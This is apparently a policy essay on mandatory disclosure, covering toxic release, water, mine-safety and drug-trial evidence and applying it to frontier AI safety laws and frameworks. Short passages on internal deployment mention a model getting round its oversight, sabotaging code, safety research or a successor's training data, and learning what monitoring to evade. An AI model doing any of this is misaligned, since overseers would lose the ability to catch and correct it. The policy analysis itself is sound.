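Economists can measure the reactions of home buyers more easily than those of other neighbours. Bui and Mayer tracked prices in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes, using repeat sales of the same houses so that changes in the mix of homes sold wouldn't distort the results. Neither the first publication of toxic release data nor the later reductions in releases had a significant effect on prices. Their estimates ruled out a gain of more than 0.5%, even where releases had fallen a lot. Releases also didn't fall faster in places with more graduates,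 registered voters or newspaper readers, though they should have if local campaigns were driving the cuts.

A ZIP code is a large area, however, so averaging across it could hide an effect on a few streets. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland studied the addition of new industries to the inventory, which began with the 1998 data, made public in 2000. News coverage of those data led buyers to pay less, but only for homes within half a mile of plants that reported more than 100 tons.

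That response puts little pressure on the plant. As Bui and Mayer point out, a manufacturer doesn't lose money when nearby houses lose value, and may even gain if it wants to buy land. A restaurant with a bad grade, by contrast, loses customers.

Officials seem to have made the most use of the inventory. Fung and colleagues describe federal regulators who had wanted stricter rules on toxic chemicals for more than a decade but lacked reliable data. The inventory gave them the data, and stricter laws followed. Some manufacturers expected this and promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out.

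### Whether pollution really fell

Nationally, reported releases fell from 16.3 billion pounds in 1987 to 3.3 billion in 1992, according to Bui and Mayer. But 82% of that fall happened in the first year. Thousands of plants can't rebuild their processes in a year, so much of the first-year drop was probably companies learning to measure their releases, which is a good reason to start the comparison in 1988. Bui and Mayer doubt that early over-reporting explains everything, since releases rose in many Massachusetts ZIP codes while they fell in others.

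Other changes in the totals also have little to do with pollution. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, examines the effect of reporting thresholds. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from just above the threshold to just below it stops reporting, and its releases seem to drop to zero. The total can also rise when new facilities start reporting. EPA (2024) attributes a 1% rise between 2021 and 2022 to natural gas processors, many of which reported for the first time in 2022.

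In 2006 two researchers compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's own pollution monitors. The monitors didn't always show the large drops that plants reported. The researchers also applied a test from forensic accounting based on Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often don't fit this pattern, and neither did the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid.

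This is indirect evidence. A monitor also picks up pollution from sources that don't report, and an odd pattern of digits doesn't show which plants were wrong or by how much. Accuracy may have improved since. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same test to later lead reports and found signs that they were more accurate. The EPA also calls plants to check suspicious reports, focusing on those with the biggest changes. An enforcement campaign in Minnesota found many plants that had failed to report, but most were small polluters, so adding them barely changed the total.

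Even accurate figures didn't measure danger, because plants report pounds, and a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which encouraged managers to reduce the weight they reported. Some switched to chemicals that weren't on the reporting list and may have been more toxic.

Publication can't explain all of the fall in releases, even the part that was real. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 to cover many of the same chemicals, and Massachusetts passed a Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* compares petroleum refineries in different states to try to separate the effects of publication and regulation. In the version that Fung and colleagues summarise, releases fell more in states with extra toxics rules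 than in states that relied on the federal inventory alone, although numerical targets didn't speed up the cuts.

The same problem affects recent figures. The EPA reports that total releases fell by 21% between 2014 and 2023, and that the largest cut in air releases came from power stations. Many coal plants closed in those years, and others had to meet a federal limit on acid gases from 2015, so power stations would have released less even if nobody had published anything.

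The inventory probably reduced pollution, partly by scaring large companies and partly by helping officials write stricter rules, but nobody has shown convincingly by how much.

### Drinking water and mines

Two later disclosure laws give clearer results, because each applied to some organisations and not to similar ones.

In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking water standards, starting with 1998. Suppliers with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request. Larger suppliers must publish it, those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also post it online.

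*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that mailing the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%. Because one state is a small sample, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated the work with 46,900 suppliers across the country. It matched suppliers above each size limit with similar ones below it and compared how violations changed in each group. After 1998, average violations per supplier per year fell by 0.023 above the 500-customer limit and rose by about 0.016 below it, a difference of 0.039, or roughly 39 fewer violations a year for every 1,000 suppliers. In its full models, the reduction was about a third, and it lasted for at least the four years observed.

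Customers are unlikely to have caused this. A water supplier is a local monopoly, so customers can't switch, and the little water they drink hardly affects its income. Baker and colleagues also found no difference between rich and poor areas, or between Democratic and Republican ones, which counts against political pressure. Mailing the report made less difference than they had found in Massachusetts. They think the most likely explanation is that having to report publicly made managers pay attention and improve how they ran the system, but they inferred this without data on what managers actually did.

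The main weakness is the violation records. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the EPA. Earlier research found that some suppliers avoided violations by choosing when and how to sample. If the new reports encouraged this practice, part of the recorded improvement would not reflect better water quality.

The mining study is useful because the law it examined covered information that was already public. Since 2000 the federal mine safety agency had posted every inspection result on its website, which few people visited. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded companies to repeat their serious citations in their financial reports. They also had to announce any "imminent danger" order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards, within four business days.

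*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the rule with other mines. Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% at the covered mines and injuries by 13%. Output per worker also fell, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue. After an imminent danger announcement, the company's shares lost an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

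The law followed an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia that killed 29 miners in April 2010. Large listed companies might have improved safety anyway, for fear of a similar disaster. To test this, the researchers looked at an earlier mine safety law, which followed similar accidents in 2006 but applied to every mine. Listed and unlisted companies responded to it in the same way. This makes fear a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the 2010 disaster was larger.

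Both studies concern violations of binding standards. Inspectors write the mine citations, and a water supplier that exceeds a limit has broken the law. Publication made an existing system of rules work better. Neither study shows what publication would do on its own, and neither does the inventory, because stricter rules accompanied it.

### Which links exist for frontier AI

Frontier AI has no standard safety measure comparable to pounds of benzene or mine citations. Because each company picks its own tests and thresholds, a reader can't rank two developers from their safety frameworks, and may struggle to tell whether one developer's new model is safer than its last. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but sets no standard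 format. The paper notes that California's privacy notices, which also lacked a standard format, were called "functionally useless".

Setting a standard number has its own risk, because AI developers could game a published score just as they could game a licensing test. Manufacturers cut their pounds when that figure made the headlines. Counting events is probably safer than scoring models. The counts could cover serious incidents, a company's breaches of its own framework, and the auditor's findings it had fixed a year later.

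A business that buys access to one model can usually switch to another without much trouble. But while a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, a software company gains nothing directly by leaving a developer whose model could help somebody make a pathogen, because other people bear most of the risk. Large customers might still leave to protect their reputations, and a government could make good safety reports a condition of its contracts.

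Investors are one possible link between publication and developers' behavior. Some frontier developers belong to companies with publicly traded shares, and the mining study suggests that investors react to a specific, dated warning even when the facts are already public. They are less likely to react to a long framework document. They may also react the wrong way, because a report that a model can find serious flaws in software describes both a danger and a product that many companies would pay for.

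Insurers could, in principle, charge careless developers more. But they would need to estimate how often disasters happen and what they cost, and nobody has a record of AI incidents with 50 deaths on which to base those estimates. Insurers can also demand confidential documents before agreeing to cover a company, so they depend less on publication than the public does.

Courts matter mainly through the threat of lawsuits. If a company breaks a published promise, its opponents can quote that promise against it. But Shen and colleagues explain that this also gives companies a reason to say less. Under AB 2013, a developer that admits to training on copyrighted work may invite a lawsuit costing far more than the penalty for a vague summary. A private person who sues over a missing disclosure must show that they lost money because of the omission, not the underlying conduct. Companies will have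 the same incentive to write vague safety reports unless regulators' penalties for vagueness outweigh the risks companies see in being honest.

The remaining links look stronger. Legislators and officials already read what developers publish, as regulators read the inventory, and they can use what they learn to write rules. Developers also read one another's reports, which makes it easier to copy a good test or notice that a rival has skipped one. Inside a company, a legal deadline and a signature may get senior managers to look at a problem that safety staff have been raising for months. The water results make this plausible. The effect would probably be smaller at companies that published detailed reports before the law.

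### What a drafter can infer

A drafter can fairly claim that compulsory publication has changed what organisations do, by about a tenth in mines and about a third in water supply. It would be wrong to claim that it will make an AI catastrophe a tenth or a third less likely. Researchers can count water violations and mine injuries because they happen thousands of times a year. The AI laws are meant to prevent events that have never happened, and a slight fall in a very small probability would never show up in the data.

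Researchers also won't be able to repeat the water study for AI. The three state laws start at different times, which would normally help researchers, but the same few companies sell in all three states. Once a company has written a framework for California, the New York law changes little for it. Researchers have no large group of similar developers outside the rules to use as a comparison, and companies above and below the revenue threshold differ in many other ways.

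That makes it more important to collect the right information from the start. A legislature that wants to know in five years whether its law worked should ask for the same few counts every year, in the same form, and keep the reports that companies published voluntarily before the law as a baseline. When definitions change, figures for earlier years should be recalculated so that nobody mistakes a new way of counting for progress. Congress's auditors raised a related problem in 2007, after the EPA let more plants file a short form instead of the detailed one. The change risked depriving communities of the details and researchers of a consistent data series.

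The evidence also favours tying publication to enforceable rules. Large developers must already keep to their own frameworks, but a company can write one that is hard to break. If the attorney general or an outside auditor published each confirmed breach, readers would have something closer to a mine citation, which describes a specific failure and isn't written by the company. Listed companies could also include these breaches in their financial reports, where the mining study suggests they would have more effect than on a government website.

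Real changes will cost money. Miners at the covered companies produced less per hour when safety improved, and safer AI development will probably mean slower releases or more spending on tests and security. If developers report after a few years that their only compliance expense has been the time spent writing the documents, legislators should suspect that little else has changed.

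## Writing the list of what must be published

The mines and water suppliers that economists studied were publishing their failures to meet limits set by others. Frontier AI has few such limits, so a lot depends on what the list requires developers to publish. A drafter can start from four existing lists. Three are in the state laws, and the fourth is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily as a way to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

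### Four lists compared

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. taking account of national and international standards and industry practice
2. setting the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
3. applying safeguards, based on the results of those tests
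4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. finding and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens
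10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round its oversight

The New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same ten subjects almost word for word. New York's wording is slightly stricter because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. No court has decided whether this requires more than California's word "approaches".

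The ten subjects cover most of what an outsider would want to know, but the list doesn't set standards for them. The law requires a company to describe its thresholds, for example, but doesn't specify how precise they must be or how strong the resulting safeguards must be.

The EU Code requires more. Signatories have to define tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards for each tier. They must state whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to go ahead with a model. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. None of the state laws requires such a forecast, though it might be the most useful item on any of the lists for officials who need to know how long they have to prepare.

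Signatories give the EU's AI Office the full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may never see it, because signatories publish a summary only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company makes that judgement first.

A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In all three states, every frontier developer must include seven facts, none of which concerns danger: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and whatever else they did to follow their framework. They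 can put all of this in the system card they would probably have published anyway.

This leaves two gaps. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue can release a model above the computing threshold and publish nothing about its risks. A company also largely decides when its next report is due, because its own framework explains when a model counts as substantially modified.

Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to somebody else. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state, but a New York developer needs the authority's agreement. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can read a company's general policy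 on internal use in its framework, but not what the company found when it applied the policy.

The nearest EU equivalent of a transparency report is the model report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares it to a model card. Unlike the American summaries, the model report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

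| What the company produces | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Changes to the framework | Public within 30 days, with a justification | Public within 30 days, with a justification | Public within 30 days, with a justification, once the framework duty starts | AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
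| Basic facts about a new model | Public | Public | Public | Firms that build on the model; AI Office on request |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Public summary from large developers | Public summary from large developers | Public summary from large developers, machine-readable | Full report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Risks from internal use | State only | State only | State only | AI Office only, in the model report |

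The EU list has stronger content than the American lists, which do more to make information public. A drafter could require developers to publish what the EU list covers, as California does for its own list, with redactions where secrecy is justified.

Two provisions outside the table are also worth copying. New York's new office can add publication requirements by regulation, without another statute. The Code requires signatories to check at least every 12 months whether they have followed their own framework, and to record each lapse and the reason for it, but it doesn't require them to publish the lapses. Illinois will come closer to requiring publication from 2028, when auditors will have to describe material departures from the law in a report that the company publishes with redactions. Illinois is the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois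 Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### Companies write the standards they must meet

All four lists share a weakness because the law mostly binds a company to its own words. If a developer promises to stop training when a model passes a particular test and then continues, the attorney general can sue, but a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break.

The arrangement is reasonable because any threshold that legislators wrote into a statute would soon be out of date. But it exposes a careful company to more legal risk than a vague one, even if both run the same tests and have the same safeguards.

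Most frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, it scored the framework, quoted the relevant passage and suggested an improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

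All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" rather than anything measurable. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that they hadn't already listed. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide.

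A low score here partly means that a framework differs from the graders' ideal, and three of the six graders had helped write the paper that set out that ideal. Scoring also involves judgement. It measures whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the company keeps it, so a company with excellent safety staff and a thin document would score badly.

The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that adopted all the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the best existing practices add up to 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Immature science can't explain that gap, because companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to name a risk officer or involve their internal auditors.

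Vagueness also weakens enforcement. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would legally count as violating a framework under SB 53. They conclude that the current documents are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

### Changes that readers miss

A company can also rewrite its promises. Under all three state laws, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. None of the laws defines "material modification" or requires the company to wait before relying on the new version. A developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the change a few weeks later.

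Publishing the new version only helps if readers can find what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often they could for the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the frameworks, along with the changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies in which companies explained their revisions. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in full, which produced 710 commitments to compare.

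Zhu defines a commitment as any statement that ties the company to a practice, from "we must" down to "we may". For each one, Zhu recorded whether the new version kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document, and then looked for new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, and what followed from a result.

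The next step was to judge each change by what a reader would learn from the company's explanation of the revision alone. A change was announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the explanation mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not how it had changed. Otherwise it was silent. For example, the changelog entry "we revised our safeguard requirements" would partly announce the removal of a safeguard.

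The "silent revision rate" comes in two versions, because partly announced changes could go either way:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes. In its changelog, it announces 6 of them, partly announces 7 and leaves out 7. The strict rate is (7 + 7) ÷ 20, or 70%. The lenient rate is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%.

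Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation. They contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict measure and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The other four revisions have no rate because xAI, which made all four, published no explanation for any of them.

| Revision | Form of explanation | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
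| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List of changes | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List of changes | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List of changes | 21 | 86% | 62% |
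| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Lists did slightly better than prose on the strict measure (61% against 70%, where lower is better), but with eight revisions that difference could easily be chance. Longer explanations weren't clearly better. Explanations with more separate items tended to miss less, though eight cases are too few to show much.

Only a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, closed the gap. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these, a small revision with five material changes, and the redline showed all five. On the strict measure, Anthropic's other explanations of the same revision didn't mention two of the five changes. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In its account of that revision, it explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments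 but didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Removing a few words can make a threshold much harder to check. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for models that speed up AI research, used to describe progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number and the dates, readers have much less basis for arguing about whether a model has reached the threshold.

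#### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu classed 54 commitments as weakened that were strengthened in some ways and weakened in others, and without them the figure is 70%. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Adding these to the strengthened commitments gives 249 changes towards more commitment and 230 towards less. Because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop, these counts don't settle whether the frameworks got better or worse overall.

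The more useful finding is that companies left 70% of the weakenings unmentioned on the strict measure, against 52% of the strengthenings, and the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. The statistical test treats every change as independent, but changes in one revision share an author and a changelog, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.022 suggests. The people who write a changelog may simply be proudest of what they added, and Zhu doesn't infer that anyone was hiding anything.

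The California law hasn't visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before it took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the duty to justify changes has failed.

#### How far to trust the numbers

A Claude language model coded the rows first, following Zhu's rulebook. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows one by one and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 of them led to one change. Fresh runs of the same model coded all the rows again, and Zhu re-examined the 249 where any run disagreed. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty.

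Those two models nearly always agreed with Zhu about whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but they agreed much less about whether the company had announced the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on the changes where all three answers were possible, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. On the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes.

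The lenient rate depends on how rows are divided between "silent" and "partly announced", a distinction on which the models and Zhu agreed for 94% of the sample. But Zhu had already moved 84 rows from "silent" to "partly announced" while settling disputes, so the 30% depends a good deal on the final reading of the rules.

Zhu was the only person who coded anything, and also wrote the rules and the hypothesis. Models from the same family may share blind spots, so their agreement is worth less than agreement between people would be. Anthropic, which makes the models, is also one of the companies in the study, and the one with the most versions. When Zhu counted whole sections of a document instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has done the same count for, say, airline safety manuals, so there is nothing to compare the figures with.

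Drafters should treat 64% as a rough estimate, since it depends on how the changes are counted. But on every count, a reader who relies on the company's own summary will miss a large share of the changes. This matters for the law because a company can satisfy SB 53 with a justification that doesn't identify each change. The EU Code requires a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, and a general description would probably meet that requirement too.

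### What to disclose about internal use

The public list is least detailed on internal use. The state laws require a summary of the company's assessments but don't specify what it must contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list that would suit a public or confidential report.

The definition covers any model, including one sold to customers, that a company's staff use for privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. The concern is that a faulty or compromised model with this access could insert flaws into code, distort safety research or corrupt its successor's training data.

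Their questions fall into four groups, and each raises its own objection.

| Group | Example of a question | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | How long do models work without a human steering them? | Rivals learn how the company works |
| Safeguards | How has the company tested its monitoring? | Attackers, or the model, learn what to evade |
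| Governance | Which uses are banned, and who has access? | The company may look careless |

For most of these they suggest publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. Some information could also come out after a delay. They support this with examples of what companies have already disclosed. Anthropic, for instance, has published that its staff reported an average fourfold increase in productivity from using an unreleased model, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

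If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

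Under one proposal, a company would publish a report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of its models changes significantly. The report would preferably be a separate document rather than a section in a system card, because a system card is published only when a model is released, and a company might use a model internally for most of a year before releasing it.

The proposal has gaps, some of which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They haven't estimated how much staff time it would take. Outsiders can't easily check the answers without access to the company's systems. Companies might also avoid examining their own practices too closely if they had to publish whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic when appearing safe or ahead of rivals is worth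 a great deal of money.

They also leave companies to decide, for now, which answers are public. A statute that did the same would reproduce the existing problem. The last of their four priority questions is the best candidate for compulsory publication. The share of training changes that a human reviews is a single number that reveals no obvious trade secret, and readers can follow it from quarter to quarter. A falling share would give somebody a specific question to ask, though it wouldn't prove danger, because automated review may be good. Companies could also publish, in general terms, whether their internal models are far more capable than their public ones. The details of monitoring are better sent to the regulator than published. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put forward its own proposal on AI used to build AI.

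### Fixed fields, thresholds and a list of every change

A drafter who wants a better list than the existing ones has three main choices to make.

Fixed fields or free text comes first. The state laws already use fixed fields for the harmless facts, such as the release date and languages, and free text for the risks. It would make more sense to have both for the risks. A form for each important test could ask for:

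- the name of the test, the date and the version of the model
- the result, and the threshold in the company's framework
- who ran the test and how long they had
- whether the result reached the threshold, and if so what the company did

A blank or a "not done" in any of these boxes would be informative. The last box is the most valuable because "no test reached our threshold" is either true or false, which makes the ban on misleading statements easier to apply. Companies would still need space to explain, since some risks won't fit the boxes and some tests will be obsolete within a year. A regulator should be able to revise the form without new legislation, as New York's office probably could.

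Illinois has taken a partial step by requiring machine-readable summaries, but without agreed fields, software can't compare them across companies.

Thresholds are harder. The state would need settled tests to set them, and those don't yet exist. But many companies will commit to very little if they can word their own thresholds however they like. A workable compromise is for the law to let each company choose its thresholds but require each one to specify a test or an event that an outsider could recognise, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, the action that follows, a deadline, the job title of the person who decides, and any exceptions.

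The exceptions matter because they can release a developer from the commitments in its own framework. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. That may be reasonable, but the exception should appear next to the commitment it qualifies.

Companies could respond by setting precise thresholds that no model is likely to reach soon, but readers could at least see this and compare thresholds across companies. Legislators could also require the best practices that some companies already follow, starting with governance. They should do this selectively, because companies would have a reason to stop making voluntary improvements if every one quickly became a legal duty.

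The list of changes is the easiest item to require, because it takes little work to produce and doesn't depend on any unsettled scientific question. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that a reader can check the list against the text. A redline would satisfy this, but it would be better to require both the list and a redline, since a redline of a heavily edited document marks every trivial edit without showing which changes matter. The law could define "material" using the study's six features, which are concrete enough for a company's lawyers to apply.

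The earlier versions also need to stay online, each with its own number and date. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance document with an itemised changelog covering four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them. Developers in the study also replaced nine files without changing the version label, and in two cases the new text was materially different.

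A company should be able to tighten its framework at once. A change that loosens it could take effect only some weeks after publication, say 30 days, and not for any model already in final testing. The wait would give people who read these documents time to ask the company about a weaker promise before it took effect. Developers will object, correctly, that this slows them down when a rule turns out to be badly written, but a regulator could waive the wait for obvious mistakes.

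## Making reports complete and truthful

A developer could fill in every item on such a list and still mislead its readers. It could run ten tests and report only the eight that went well, or describe an alarming result so blandly that nobody noticed it. Drug companies did both for decades. Researchers know how much went missing because the companies had to send the FDA their trial data, including data from trials that never reached a medical journal.

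### Trials that doctors never saw

In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, published a study with several colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They started with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the measure the company had chosen in advance. Journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently successful, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

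Turner's team also worked out how much the drugs seemed to help, using a standard measure:

effect size = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation of patients' scores

The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs worked on average, but less well than doctors had reason to believe. The study couldn't show whether trials went unpublished because companies never wrote them up or because editors rejected them.

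The best-known legal case concerned paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil. The FDA hadn't approved it for depressed children, but doctors could prescribe it to them anyway. The company had run at least five trials in children and teenagers but published only one. An internal document from 1998 advised staff to control the release of the data to limit commercial damage.

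No law required the company to publish those trials, so in June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued under the state's general fraud law, arguing that the company had deceived doctors by promoting favorable results and hiding the rest. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing and settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million, less than 5% of what Spitzer's complaint said it earned in 2002 from prescriptions for young people with mood disorders. More usefully for doctors, it also agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

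### Registration, and a law that many ignored

Researchers register a clinical trial by posting an entry in a public database before the first patients join. The entry states what the trial will test, how many people it will include, and which result will count as success. Readers can then see when a result is missing or when the published article has switched to a more flattering measure.

The US government opened such a database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies ignored it or filled it in badly. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would stop publishing trials that hadn't been registered at the start. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

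In 2007, Congress extended the registration requirement to more clinical trials and required sponsors (the companies or universities responsible for trials) to post results. A sponsor must register most trials beyond the earliest stage within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must post the results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main measure, though it can wait longer if it is still seeking the product's first approval. The government can fine violators up to $10,000 a day and withhold federal grants.

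Many clinical trial sponsors were slow to report results as the law required. Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015 that only 13% of 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law had posted results on time. In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials due to report under the clearer rules that took effect in 2017. They found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and that the on-time share hadn't improved since the middle of 2018. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. A public tracker run by Goldacre's group at Oxford later showed that roughly three-quarters of due trials had reported, whether on time or late.

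That improvement came without any fines. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and by 2025 it had sent only a handful and fined nobody. The National Institutes of Health was no stricter with its own grant holders. When federal inspectors checked 72 trials it had funded, results for 37 were late or missing, and it had kept funding the researchers responsible.

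In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found evidence that registration changes what gets published. Among large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 17 of 30 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main measure before 2000. After 2000, when researchers had to state that measure publicly in advance, 2 of 25 did (8%).

Every trial after 2000 was registered and none before was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, for example, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations, including industry co-funding and the use of a placebo, and these didn't explain the drop. The result is a strong hint that registration reduced exaggeration, but it comes from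 a small set of trials.

Turner's later work supports the same conclusion. In 2022 he and his colleagues repeated the antidepressant study with four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported about half of the unfavourable trials, a much larger share than for the older drugs, and had exaggerated effect sizes by half as much.

### What got results posted

The journal editors achieved more in a few months than the threat of fines did in a decade, because researchers wanted to publish in their journals and the editors could refuse them without going to court.

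Warnings to individual sponsors also worked. Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* in 2021 that the FDA had sent only a few dozen preliminary letters about missing information, but nearly all the recipients fixed the problem, usually within weeks. British universities, which had been very poor at posting results, improved quickly after a parliamentary committee wrote to them in 2019 and said it would summon those that lagged behind. The Oxford tracker made this kind of pressure easier by naming each overdue trial and its sponsor, which was possible only because the register showed which results were due.

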